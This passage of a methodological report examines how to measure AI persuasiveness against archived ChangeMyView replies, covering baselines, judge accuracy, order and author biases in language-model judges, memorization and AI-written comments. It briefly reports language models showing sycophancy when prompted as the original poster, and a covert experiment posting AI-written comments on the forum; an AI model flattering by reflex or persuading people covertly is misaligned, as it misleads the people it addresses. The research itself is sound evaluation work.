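Two features of the sample may have put the human replies at a disadvantage. The researchers selected as many human replies expressing trust as expressing knowledge, although trust is unusual among delta winners. Their delta winners also include the winning author's earlier comments, so some raters may have seen a comment from the middle of an exchange, without the messages it answered, next to an AI reply written for the original post.

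### Why GPT-3.5 lost one comparison and won another

The two academic studies reached opposite results with GPT-3.5.

| | Verma and colleagues | Dönmez and Falenska |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,000, on politics | 100, on social and political topics |
| Task for GPT-3.5 | Argue in about 120 words, in a set style, with supplied evidence | Change the poster's view in at most 600 tokens |
| Human baseline | Apparently delta winners and upvoted replies | Delta winners |
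| Judges | 1,879 Mechanical Turk workers | 40 workers on Prolific, a similar site |
| Result | Human replies ranked higher | GPT-3.5 chosen in 83% of cases |

The instructions seem a more likely cause of this than the human baseline, since GPT-3.5 did better against the human replies that should have been stronger. Verma and colleagues suspect that the demand for evidence made GPT-3.5 write essay-like replies with no regard for the reader. The 600-token limit also allowed replies of roughly 450 words, nearly four times the length they had requested. Neither comparison of raters' preferences matched the replies for length.

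OpenAI's evaluators placed GPT-3.5 almost level with human replies. A model of that name has lost to, tied with and beaten archived human replies in different comparisons, so no single result should be quoted as its level of persuasiveness.

### From style to persuasion

AI replies that share features with delta-winning replies would not necessarily win deltas themselves. Dönmez and Falenska write that GPT-3.5 tends to match a post's intent, and that people might be as likely to be convinced by its replies as by human ones if such matching does change minds.

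The condition matters because the features correlated with success among human writers. Suppose 200 careful challengers and 800 careless ones write one reply each. Careful replies win a delta 5% of the time and careless ones 0.5%. The phrase "I understand your perspective" appears in 60% of the careful replies and 10% of the careless ones, but has no effect on anybody.

The 200 replies with the phrase would still win 6.4 deltas on average, or 3.2%, while the 800 without it would win 7.6, or 0.95%. The phrase appears to more than triple the success rate because careful people use it more often. An AI can put it at the top of every reply without being careful, so its success will depend on the rest of what it writes.

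The archive shows how often replies earn a delta when their writers chose to use a given phrase, which causal inference writes as P(delta | phrase). A prediction about AI requires P(delta | do(phrase)), the success rate if somebody inserted the phrase regardless of who wrote the reply.

The choice of features can also change the prediction. *In Knowledge we Trust*, an article about the earlier study of human replies, lists trust, knowledge and similarity as the three keys to changing minds, which makes an AI that constantly expresses trust look promising. Dönmez and Falenska found that trust was rare among winners, so such an AI would look unusual by their results. They suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because they selected posts differently.

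Similarity to the original post is just as ambiguous, because it can look like a strength or a weakness depending on the measure. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) found that AI replies follow a post's style more closely than human replies do, and that they are more respectful, more positive and closer to textbook standards of argument. But in Tan and colleagues' pairs, winning replies used different content words from the post, and after truncation they also matched its pattern of common words less closely.

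The raters' choices don't support the inference either. The raters preferred GPT-3.5 even though its replies conveyed less of the two dimensions most typical of delta winners. Their preference stayed about the same whether the human reply expressed knowledge or trust. But with 25 cases for each combination of dimensions, only a large difference would have been visible.

Some researchers don't count resemblance as evidence of persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of work made public up to October 2025, excludes studies that measure only features of a text and not how recipients respond to it. Under that rule, the comparison of nine dimensions wouldn't qualify on its own.

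A better test is to vary the feature deliberately. Dönmez and Falenska describe an experiment in which Breum and colleagues (2024) had a language model write arguments that conveyed chosen dimensions, such as knowledge or trust. People rated arguments that combined knowledge, trust, support and status as the most persuasive, and found knowledge especially convincing. This is more direct evidence that the dimensions matter, although it comes from artificial dialogues and ratings. Researchers could apply the idea to archived posts by showing raters the same AI reply with and without the opening that expresses understanding, while keeping the argument and length the same.

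## Replacing the original poster with raters, classifiers or language models

Dönmez and Falenska paid raters to decide which reply would change another person's view. Researchers can also use a classifier or a language model for this. Both are cheaper than human raters and can score thousands of archived replies, so researchers can more easily check how often their scores match original posters' judgments.

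| Substitute judge | What it gets | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | The post and one or two replies | A grade or a choice between the replies |
| Classifier | Features of the text, sometimes of a whole conversation | A predicted chance of a delta |
| Language model | The post, a reply and written instructions | A yes or no, a score or a choice |

### Paid raters

A rater and an original poster usually answer different questions. *Persuasion Index* (2026) compares persuasion datasets and lists who labeled each one. In one dataset, crowdworkers judged which of two debate arguments was more convincing. In another, participants rated their own attitude before and after reading an argument. The ChangeMyView dataset has 8,526 replies, labeled by whether the original poster awarded a delta.

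Noels and colleagues similarly distinguish direct outcomes, such as a change in attitude, from proxy indicators, such as how effective a message seems. The grades that OpenAI collected are proxy indicators, since nobody measured the evaluators' own views before and after they read a reply.

Dönmez and Falenska gave each rater two attention checks, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain their results. But every pair included a reply by GPT-3.5, so the results can't show how often the same raters would have preferred a reply that won a delta to a human reply that didn't.

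*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which language models recognized winning arguments about as well as people did. If that also holds for ChangeMyView, raters would pick the delta winner in perhaps 60% of closely matched pairs, roughly the same rate as language models. That is only a guess, but it would be easy to measure the actual rate by including pairs of human-written arguments in the rating task. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 100 such pairs and about 5 with 400.

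### Classifiers trained on deltas

Some classifiers use only the reply as input, but the *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018) also uses the original poster's reasoning, because an argument's persuasiveness depends on how it connects with that reasoning.

*Changing Views* (2019) describes a classifier for whole chains of comments, each running from the original post down one branch of the discussion. The researchers used 55,199 chains from the Winning Arguments corpus, of which 7,370 were successful, and tested the classifier on another 15,304, of which 2,239 were successful. Always predicting failure would have been right for about 85% of the test chains. Matched pairs avoid this problem because each pair has exactly one winner.

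The researchers also left out chains that contained only the post and one reply, because none of them was successful, presumably because a delta is itself a further comment. But a new AI reply to an archived post forms this kind of chain, so the classifier would have to judge a kind of text that was absent from its training data.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, tested several judges on the same 800 held-out matched pairs. To build their own judge, they had a language model compare exchanges two at a time and describe how they differed. They grouped these descriptions into 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on every feature, and they used a logistic regression to find which scores were associated with deltas.

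| Judge | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' hand-built text features | 63.8% |
| The 29 discovered features | 62.6% |
| Embeddings (3,072 numbers that represent the text) | 61.6% |
| Word count alone | 59.3% |
| Language model asked directly, without training | 56.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the top three can't be ranked. But the language model, which had no examples to learn from, did no better than counting words.

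The results have also changed little in ten years. Tan and colleagues had already reached 65.1% on root replies in 2016. Ties between equally good replies could explain part of the gap from a perfect score, but 70% of the pairs would have to be ties to limit the best possible score to 65%, which seems high. The rest of the gap could come from information missing from the text, such as the challenger's delta total, or from the poster's personal reasons. *Change My View?* calls the delta an "idiosyncratic" signal.

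### Scoring replies by persuasion strategy

Labruna and colleagues tried to get better judgments out of language models by having them consider six persuasion strategies separately:

- Attack on reputation means criticizing a person or group instead of the argument.
- Justification means supporting a statement with an explanation or appeal.
- Simplification means making a problem look simpler than it is.
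- Distraction means drawing attention away from the main topic.
- A call urges the reader to act or think in a certain way.
- Manipulative wording uses loaded, confusing or exaggerated language.

The method works as follows:

1. Give the model the original post, one reply and the definition of one strategy. Ask it to discuss the reply's strengths and weaknesses and whether the reply uses the strategy. If the model isn't sure, it should assume that the strategy is absent.

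2. Give the model its own analysis, along with the post and reply, and ask for a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10.

3. Repeat both steps for the other five strategies, and then do the same for the second reply in the pair.

4. Average the six scores for each reply and choose the reply with the higher average. If they tie, have a model rephrase the replies and score them again.

In a second version, a small neural network replaces step 4. For each reply, it receives the six scores and their average, variance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the scores are spread). It learns from 2,746 pairs with known winners how much weight to give each number. This version combines a language model with a classifier trained on deltas.

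If the model analyzes the reply that guests with foot pain should keep their shoes on, it might find a clear justification and no distraction. But in step 2 it rates how persuasive the reply is, not how much it distracts, so the reply could still get a 7 after the distraction analysis. The six scores are probably more like repeated ratings of the same reply's persuasiveness than measurements of six different things.

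Labruna and colleagues tested five language models on the 807 held-out pairs from the Winning Arguments corpus:

| What the language model does | Pairs correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Scores the reply alone | 53.8% to 56.7% |
| Scores the reply after seeing the post | 59.0% to 62.0% |
| Sees the post, scores the reply and explains the score | 54.5% to 61.5% |
| Uses six strategies and averages the scores | 60.6% to 62.8% |
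| Uses six strategies and the trained network | 61.3% to 64.5% |

OpenAI's o3 produced the best result, 64.5%, with the trained network. With 807 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 68%. The trained network beat simple averaging for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only for o3.

All five models improved by 3 to 6 points when they could see the post. The strategies helped less. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a single score based on the post and reply did slightly better than the average of six strategy scores, and it took one prompt per reply instead of 12.

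Accuracy also varied by topic. With averaged scores, Google's Gemma 3 picked the winner in 70% of the pairs about food and culture but only 59% of those about economics and politics.

The researchers had first tried showing a model both replies and asking which was more persuasive. The four models they tested strongly favored whichever reply came second. They were right in 78% to 85% of pairs when the winning reply came second, but in only 31% to 38% when it came first. When the order was random, accuracy was between 56% and 60%. Randomizing cancels the bias on average, but many individual verdicts still depend on the order.

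### Language models as the original poster

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* gives language models the original poster's task of deciding whether a single reply deserves a delta. The researchers selected 2,262 posts with at least one root reply that won a delta without further discussion. They paired each winning reply with a randomly chosen losing root reply from the same thread, which produced 3,016 pairs. Eight models then judged the replies one at a time.

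The first-person prompt addresses the model as the original poster and has it decide whether the challenger's reply has changed "your view". The third-person prompt has the model predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply changed the poster's view. The prompts are otherwise nearly identical, and both require the model to justify its answer.

In the first-person version, the models were right about 54% to 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best and GPT-4o-mini did worst. The researchers report the results as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

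κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Since half of the replies won a delta, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and κ is 2*p*ₒ − 1. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 58.9% gives a κ of 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These scores are for single replies, but they can also be read as pairwise accuracies. Let *h* be the share of winning replies that a model accepts and *f* the share of losing replies that it accepts. If the model chooses the accepted reply in each pair, and a coin toss settles the pairs where it accepts both or neither, its pairwise accuracy is

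½ + ½(*h* − *f*)

Its accuracy is the same on single replies when half of them are winners. On these pairs, the eight models therefore did about as well as Labruna and colleagues' simplest prompts and worse than their strategy-based method.

Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the winning replies but also 75% of the losing ones. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% of the winning replies and 27% of the losing ones.

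The assigned role mattered at least as much as the choice of model. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than as original posters. Gemini awarded deltas to about 80% of all replies as the original poster and about 20% as an observer, and its decisions in the two roles matched only 41% of the time. If researchers used Gemini to estimate the share of AI replies that would win a delta, their estimate would depend heavily on which role they prompted it to play.

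The researchers suggest that the first-person prompt encourages more sycophancy, or excessive agreement, than the observer prompt because it presents the challenger's argument as addressed to the model. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately.

### Where models and original posters disagree

The same study compares the features of replies that persuaded original posters with those that persuaded the models in the first-person version. Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both. But replies whose vocabulary differed from the post's were more likely to earn a delta from the original poster (odds ratio 1.15) and less likely to persuade the models (odds ratio 0.91).

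In the Taylor Swift thread, a language model might therefore have preferred a reply about her singing to the one that won the delta.

The models were also less likely to be persuaded when the original post was long or when a reply used words like "we" and "our". Both patterns were weaker among original posters, and the one for "we" and "our" wasn't statistically significant.

Replies that relied only on emotion won deltas 42% of the time but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals. However, only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the 42% figure could be off by more than 10 points.

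The models agreed with each other more than with original posters. Even the two that agreed least had a κ of 0.19, higher than the best model's agreement with the deltas. A second language model is therefore a poor check on the first, since both may make the same mistakes.

Language models seem better at imitating outside readers than at predicting deltas. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) checked GPT-4o against 211 human verdicts on short texts that each defend one of two debate arguments. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 77% of the time. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows why agreement with raters isn't enough, since a model could learn what outside readers find persuasive and still predict deltas poorly.

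### What 63% agreement would do to a result

An inaccurate judge can make an AI look less persuasive than it is. Suppose that original posters would have preferred the AI reply to the human one in a share *t* of pairs, and that the judge agrees with them in a share *a*. If the judge is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction, the AI's observed win rate is

*o* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *a*)

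With a true win rate of 80% and a judge who is right 63% of the time, this is

0.80 × 0.63 + 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.578

The AI would win only about 58% of the comparisons, because the judge would mistake many of its wins for losses but few of its losses for wins.

| True AI win rate | Observed, 63% agreement | Observed, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 54% | 62% |
| 80% | 58% | 74% |
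| 100% | 63% | 90% |

Even an AI that original posters always preferred would win no more than 63% of comparisons with the less accurate judge. But OpenAI reported scores of roughly 80% to 90% for its later models, and GPT-3.5 won 83 of 100 cases in Dönmez and Falenska's study. (OpenAI pooled grades from different threads, so the calculation fits its results only approximately.)

Dönmez and Falenska used the majority vote of three raters, which can be more accurate than a single rater. If each rater were right 63% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 69% of the time, still well below 83%.

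At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. The raters may agree with original posters more than 63% of the time, or their mistakes may favor the AI because the raters respond to something that deltas don't measure.

A good argument supports the first explanation. The 63% figure comes from language models and classifiers, not from people, and from pairs that Tan and colleagues chose for their similarity. A judge may struggle to choose between two replies about medical exceptions to a shoe rule but easily choose between a detailed argument and a lazy one. If AI replies are much better than most human replies, pairs that compare the two would be easier to judge, and agreement on them could be 90%. An observed win rate of 80% would then imply a true rate of 87.5%.

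*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* offers some evidence against this. It paired winning replies with random losing ones, and the models still scored only 54% to 59%, so looser matching alone evidently doesn't make the task easy for them. But the models judged each reply without seeing the other, and two human replies may differ less than an AI reply and a human one. People might also be better at the task than language models.

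### Why a judge may fail on AI replies

The second explanation doesn't require a judge with a preference for AI. Choosing the longer reply identified the winner in 59% of the pairs tested by Arnaudo and colleagues. If researchers used this rule to compare human replies with AI replies that were always longer, the AI would win every comparison. All of the rule's errors would favor the AI, so the limit in the previous calculation wouldn't apply.

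For the general case, let *a*₁ be the judge's accuracy when the AI reply is really better and *a*₂ its accuracy when the human reply is better. The observed win rate is

*o* = *ta*₁ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *a*₂)

Suppose the AI and the humans are equally persuasive, so *t* is 0.5, and the judge is right 95% of the time when the AI's reply is better but only 25% of the time when the human's is. The judge's overall accuracy is 60%, similar to the results above, yet the AI wins 85% of the comparisons. Researchers couldn't detect this bias by testing the judge on pairs of human replies.

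Fluent writing could cause such a bias. Clear paragraphs and careful grammar may reflect effort in a human reply, but a language model can write this way even when its argument is weak.

A language model used as a judge may have further biases. Such models favor replies whose vocabulary is close to the post's, and AI replies tend to follow a post's style closely, so a model might rate AI replies higher for a quality that didn't help human challengers win deltas. This would need testing, because vocabulary and style aren't the same thing.

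A model might also prefer text that resembles its own. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) examines a related problem, in which AI judges change their scores according to the author named on a text. The changes don't always favor the judge's own company. Claude, Anthropic's model, scored one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival, while Google's Gemini scored another 0.28 lower when the label named a rival. Researchers can avoid this by removing the labels, but a judge may still recognize AI writing from its style.

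If a model judge remembered the archived threads from its training, its accuracy on the human replies in them would also overstate how well it could judge new AI replies. The low accuracies suggest that the models didn't remember much, but even a little memorization would inflate the measured accuracy.

Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked 15 AI models using a scorer trained on human preferences. Length partly predicts those preferences, but removing its effect barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.93). The study compared AI models only with each other, however, and length could matter more in a comparison with people.

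Labruna and colleagues also applied their trained method to an Anthropic dataset in which people rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The method's typical error in predicting the ratings was 0.82 points, compared with 1.44 to 1.55 for simple prompts. The method had an advantage because it was trained on part of the dataset and could learn what readers typically answered. Some of the arguments were written by AI, but the researchers don't report separate results for them.

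Researchers could test whether a judge favors fluent writing by having a language model polish archived human replies without changing their arguments. If the judge scored the polished versions much higher than the originals, part of an AI's lead over human replies could also come from polish.

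## How the choice of threads and replies changes the result

Even if the judge always agreed with the original posters, an AI model's score would depend on which posts and human replies the researchers chose. Some of these choices can change the score by far more than the margin of error.

### Posters who are open to change

People choose to post on ChangeMyView. The forum's wiki, as Tan and colleagues quoted it, describes posters as users who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". Someone who holds a view firmly and doesn't want to change it has little reason to start a thread about it.

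In a live experiment, open-minded participants would probably be easier for everyone to persuade. In an archival test, the posters never read the AI's reply, so their openness can only affect the result through the posts they wrote and the deltas they gave. An open-minded poster may admit doubts or leave a weak point exposed. This helps both the AI and the human challengers, and if it helps them equally, the AI's percentile won't change. But if the weak point is so obvious that every challenger finds it, the AI may lose an advantage it would have had against a better-defended view. It is unknown whether open-minded posters raise or lower the AI's percentile overall.

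A poster who is open to changing their mind may award a delta for a modest point that would not persuade a stubborn person. Replies that won deltas are therefore probably easier to beat than replies that persuaded stubborn people.

Researchers could add opinions from people who never asked for a debate. But those people wouldn't have awarded deltas, and many wouldn't have explained their reasons, so the AI would have much less to respond to.

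### Which threads remain

Tan and colleagues had already left out threads whose posters had deleted their accounts. Dönmez and Falenska removed another 2.3% of the posts and 5.3% of the comments when they cleaned the data.

Nobody knows which way deleted posts bias the comparison. People may delete a post because good replies embarrassed them or because the replies were useless. Researchers could save new threads within minutes of posting, but they would have to wait for enough threads and decide whether to keep text that its author wanted to remove.

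Moderators' removal of rule-breaking comments lowers the AI's score, because the remaining human replies are better on average. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, the forum replaces the text of a removed comment with "Comment removed by moderator", so a public copy of the thread doesn't contain the original text.

Leaving out removed comments probably has little effect on the result. Suppose moderators removed 5% of the original replies, and an AI beats 84% of the rest. Even if the AI would have beaten every removed reply, restoring them would raise its score only to about 85%. Moderators can still see removed comments that their authors haven't deleted, so researchers could ask for access, but a change of less than one point hardly justifies the intrusion.

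Some researchers also require a minimum number of challengers in each thread, such as the 10 that Tan and colleagues required for their matched pairs. This favors popular topics and brings in more late replies. Late challengers win fewer deltas, but a rater who reads one of their replies on its own may still think it is good, so it is unclear how a minimum affects a comparison with random replies. If the AI has to beat the best reply in each thread, a minimum makes the test harder, because a thread with more challengers is more likely to contain an excellent reply.

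The strictest common filter keeps only threads in which someone won a delta. This removes most of the active threads that Tan and colleagues studied, since posters kept their view in about 70% of them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* also requires that a root reply won a delta without further discussion, which leaves about 11% of the corpus. The stricter rule is justified because an AI that gets one message should be compared with humans who succeeded in one message.

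Requiring a delta also changes the mix of topics. Tan and colleagues found that posters were most likely to change their views about food and books, and least likely to change them about government or about sex and weight. A sample of threads with deltas will therefore have a smaller share of political threads than the forum does.

Keeping only threads in which a human reply earned a delta could raise or lower the AI's score. The AI faces stronger competition, because every thread contains at least one human reply that worked. But each post also contains something its author was ready to concede, and the AI may find it too. The rule also excludes posts on which every human challenger failed, where a new argument from an AI might stand out most. Researchers can keep both kinds of thread and report them separately, though threads without a delta have no winning reply to compare with the AI's.

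### Random, delta-winning and best replies

The choice of human replies can matter more than any of these filters. Suppose the quality of human replies follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the AI's reply always scores +1. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The AI beats a random human reply with probability

Φ(1) = 0.84

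Suppose replies that won deltas are somewhat better, with the same spread but a mean of +0.5. The AI beats one of these with probability

Φ(1 − 0.5) = 0.69

If persuasiveness is normally distributed across replies, a reply one standard deviation above the mean beats a random reply with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. It beats the best of *n* random replies only if it beats all of them, which has probability Φ(1)ⁿ, or about 0.18 for ten replies.

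| The AI's opponent | How often the AI wins |
|---|---|
| Random reply | 84% |
| Reply that won a delta | 69% |
| Best of 3 random replies | 60% |
| Best of 10 random replies | 18% |
| Best of 20 random replies | 3% |

The AI is equally good in every row. Its developer could truthfully report that it beats 84% of human replies, even though it usually loses to the best reply in a thread with ten human replies. OpenAI's phrase "persuasive human responses" could mean typical replies or delta winners, and the choice between them would change the result by 15 points in this example.

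Random human replies are the right baseline if the concern is that someone could flood a forum with comments as good as its members' own. The best reply in the thread is a better baseline if the question is whether an AI would add anything for a poster who already has ten human answers. That comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, though, because its single reply is compared with the best of ten. A fairer version would let the model write ten replies and have someone choose the best.

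Researchers can report all three baselines instead of picking one. The main drawback is lower precision. If 3,000 ratings cover the AI and one human group, each gets 1,500. With three human groups, each of the four gets 750, and the margin of error becomes about 1.4 times as wide. People may also quote whichever figure suits them, but the other two will appear alongside it in the paper.

### Why delta winners look less exceptional to other readers

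The original poster chose these replies but other readers judge them, which is why they average only +0.5 even though they beat roughly 99% of competing replies.

A reply can persuade someone because it is good in general or because it happens to suit that person. In the Taylor Swift thread, the poster cared about the singer's support for other artists. A rater who doesn't care about that can still be persuaded by whatever general quality the reply has, but the reply no longer benefits from the match. Replies chosen because they persuaded one poster therefore tend to do less well with other raters, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

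The size of the drop depends on how similarly people react to the same reply. Suppose delta winners are the 1% of replies that the poster found most persuasive. On a normal distribution, they would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in the poster's opinion. If the correlation between two readers' reactions is *r*, another reader will give them an average of

2.67 × *r*

| Correlation *r* | Delta winners' average with a new reader | How often an AI at +1 beats them |
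|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 0.19 | +0.5 | 69% |
| 0.5 | +1.3 | 35% |
| 1 | +2.7 | 0% |

The figure of +0.5 therefore corresponds to readers who agree only slightly. If they agreed perfectly, an AI at +1 would never beat a delta winner.

The correlation is unknown. The eight language models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* agreed only slightly with original posters, which suggests a low value, but this result may not apply to people. The gap between winning replies and other replies is probably smaller than in the model used here, because posters miss some good replies and don't acknowledge everyone who persuaded them.

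Dönmez and Falenska's raters preferred GPT-3.5 to a reply that had won a delta in 83 cases out of 100. To raters who share little of the posters' taste, many such replies would look fairly ordinary, so the result may not mean that GPT-3.5 outdid the forum's most persuasive replies.

The best reply in a thread can seem less persuasive to a new rater in the same way. Suppose one rater picks the best of ten replies and a second compares it with the AI's. If their reactions correlate at 0.5, the AI wins about 60% of the time instead of 18%. Using the first rater's scores for both steps would create the opposite problem, since a reply might have come first only because that rater scored it too generously. Researchers should have several people choose the best reply and other people compare it with the AI's, which takes many more ratings.

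### Unequal writing conditions

Human challengers write under time pressure because early replies win more deltas. A member who takes all evening to refine an argument may be the tenth to reply. A model doesn't face this trade-off, and the rater can't tell how long the human reply took to write.

Challengers also write for one reader, in a discussion that is already under way. Tan and colleagues point out that someone who arrives late can read other people's attempts and improve on them. This helps the challenger persuade the original poster, but may make the reply less convincing to a rater who sees it alone. In a thread about taking shoes off indoors, for example, if three people have already mentioned guests with foot pain, the next challenger may skip that point and argue about cold floors instead. The rater may then wonder why the reply leaves out the obvious objection, which the AI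 raised.

Researchers could show the model every comment that came before the human reply and ask it to write the next one, then show raters the same discussion. The model and the human would have the same information, and either could borrow arguments from earlier challengers. But raters would have to read far more, and they might get tired or be influenced by the other comments.

Researchers tell the model to persuade the poster, but forum members get no such instruction, and some of them write to correct a detail or to amuse other readers. This gives the AI an advantage, especially over randomly chosen replies. Removing short replies and obvious questions reduces the advantage, but the human baseline then no longer represents everything people post.

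#### Length

AI models also tend to write more, according to earlier research cited in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026). This could explain part of their lead.

A loose limit on reply length doesn't remove length bias. Arnaudo and colleagues restricted replies to between 20 and 1,200 words to reduce it, but one reply could still be 60 times as long as another. Dönmez and Falenska sampled human and AI replies of varying lengths for their raters, which prevents every AI reply from being long but doesn't make the two replies in each pair equal in length.

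A stricter method is to give the model the human reply's word count as a target and discard any AI reply that misses it by more than, say, 10%. But this removes a real advantage of the AI, which can easily write 400 careful words and would do so on a real forum too. Researchers should therefore report results with and without matching, because the matched results show how persuasive the model is at the same length as a human, and the unmatched results are closer to how it would perform without a length target.

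#### Knowledge of later events

A model may also know what happened after the post. Suppose somebody wrote in 2014 that same-sex marriage wouldn't be legal throughout the United States for another generation. People replying at the time could cite polls and court cases, but a model can mention that the Supreme Court legalized it in 2015, which settles the matter for a rater today.

Hindsight should matter less when the disagreement is about values. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* classified 44.7% of its posts as claims about values, 28.0% as claims of fact and 27.3% as claims about policy. Later evidence could therefore be relevant to more than half of the posts, though many of them won't depend on it.

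Researchers can instruct the model to use only information available on the date of the post, and then remove replies that mention later events. But they can't remove the model's knowledge of how things turned out, and the raters know too. Using recent posts reduces this problem, but older posts are less likely to include AI-written comments.

### Threads in the training data

A model's training data may include the thread and the reply that won a delta. The model might then have learned, for example, that the person who wrote the Taylor Swift post cared about Swift's character.

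The post itself can also reveal which argument worked. Posters sometimes add a note such as "Edit: view changed, I hadn't thought about guests with foot pain." If researchers include this note in the prompt, the model can use the argument without having memorized the thread. Archival tests need the filter that Tan and colleagues used against such edits. The filter excludes some usable posts, and it can't remove edits from the data the model was already trained on.

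Having memorized the winning reply may help a model less than expected, because a rater, not the original poster, judges its reply. In the invented example, a model that copied the delta winner would fall from +1 to an average of +0.5. Having memorized the whole thread would help more, since the model could combine the best points from ten people.

Arnaudo and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose training data is more recent than the Winning Arguments corpus. They gave it 1,600 posts with replies, half of which had won a delta, and asked it whether each reply had changed the poster's view. One version of the prompt did not mention the forum. The other used the same text but named ChangeMyView and explained the delta, which should make a memorized outcome easier to recall.

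The model was right 53.6% of the time whether or not the prompt named the forum. The estimated difference was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +2.3. Naming the forum made the model answer "yes" more often, which raised its accuracy on delta winners from 37.9% to between 43% and 46% and lowered its accuracy on the other replies from 69.4% to between 62% and 64%.

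Comparing the model's scores with and without the forum's name can miss memorization, because a model could recognize a post from its wording alone. But a model that remembered many outcomes should have scored well above 53.6%, so this one probably remembered very few. The result applies to one small model that judged replies, and a larger model might still draw on old threads when writing replies.

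Other evidence suggests that the effect of including a text in training data can fade. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of math and coding test questions to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. The models' scores on those tests jumped, but the advantage shrank as training continued and could end up close to zero. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the tests had correct answers. A famous thread that many websites have copied might have a stronger effect.

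Outsiders can rarely check directly whether a commercial model's training data included the archived threads. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that developers of closed models don't disclose their training data, and that tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text often give weak signals on modern models. OpenAI reports that o1 almost always refuses requests to reproduce training data, but these refusals don't rule out contamination, because a model could restate an argument from its training data in new words.

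The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use posts written after the model's training data ends. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compares results on Stack Exchange pages from 2008 to 2018 with results on Hacker News pages from early 2026. Models had no consistent advantage on the older pages. This is mildly reassuring, but the two sites differ in more than the age of their pages. The comparison also excludes ChangeMyView because its threads came from both periods, and the researchers say they can't rule out contamination.

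If the test uses new posts, each new model has to be tested on a later set, so a higher score could mean that the model improved or that the posts were easier. Running older models on the same later posts would help tell these explanations apart, as long as those models are still available.

### AI-written replies in the human baseline

In recent threads, some of the "human" replies may come from an AI. A covert University of Zurich experiment posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes 1,532 of them. Researchers can remove comments from accounts they know about, but other people may have used AI without saying so.

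La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, estimated how common machine-written comments were in 51 Reddit communities, including ChangeMyView, from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of at least 99%, and examined only comments of at least 250 tokens. Machine-written text reached about 8% of comments in r/teenagers in February 2023. Discussion forums, including ChangeMyView, had the lowest rates, and none exceeded the 1.28% that r/politics reached in one month.

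A share this small would hardly affect a comparison with random replies. If 1.28% of the human baseline were really AI replies as good as the model's own, the model's score in the invented example would fall from 84.1% to 83.7%. With a share of 20%, it would fall to about 77%.

Replies that won deltas could contain more AI text than ordinary replies. If 2% of replies were AI-written and won deltas three times as often as human ones, they would make up almost 6% of the winners.

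The estimates by La Cava and colleagues are also deliberately low, and they end in December 2024. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect text from only one of the language models tested, GPT-4o, in Reddit comments. A second detector, Binoculars, could also detect text from Claude Sonnet 4. The two detectors gave conflicting results on whether machine-written comments had become less common in informational communities relative to others.

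Researchers could use a detector to remove AI-written replies from the human baseline. A cautious detector will miss many of them, but a strict one may also remove replies by people who write unusually polished prose, which would weaken the human baseline and raise the AI's score.

A safer remedy is to use only replies posted before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Even a cutoff a few months later would be riskier, because *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* classifies some comments from the first three months after the release as AI-assisted. Older replies make the test somewhat less relevant, because their topics become dated and the threads have had more chances to enter the model's training data.

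### Two remedies that conflict

For a model whose training data ended in 2021, researchers could have used threads from most of 2022. The posts would have been new to the model, and people would almost certainly have written the replies. Current models have training data from well after 2022, so no thread is both new to them and almost certain to have human-written replies.

Researchers can run the test on one set of threads from before late 2022 and another from after the model's training cutoff. The model may remember the old threads, which would tend to raise its score on them. The new threads may contain AI-written replies, which would tend to lower its score on them if the model is better than the average human. Both problems should make the old score higher than the new one. If the scores are similar, neither problem is likely to be large, unless a difference in topics hides it. If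 the old score is much higher, the researchers will know that something is wrong but not which problem is responsible.

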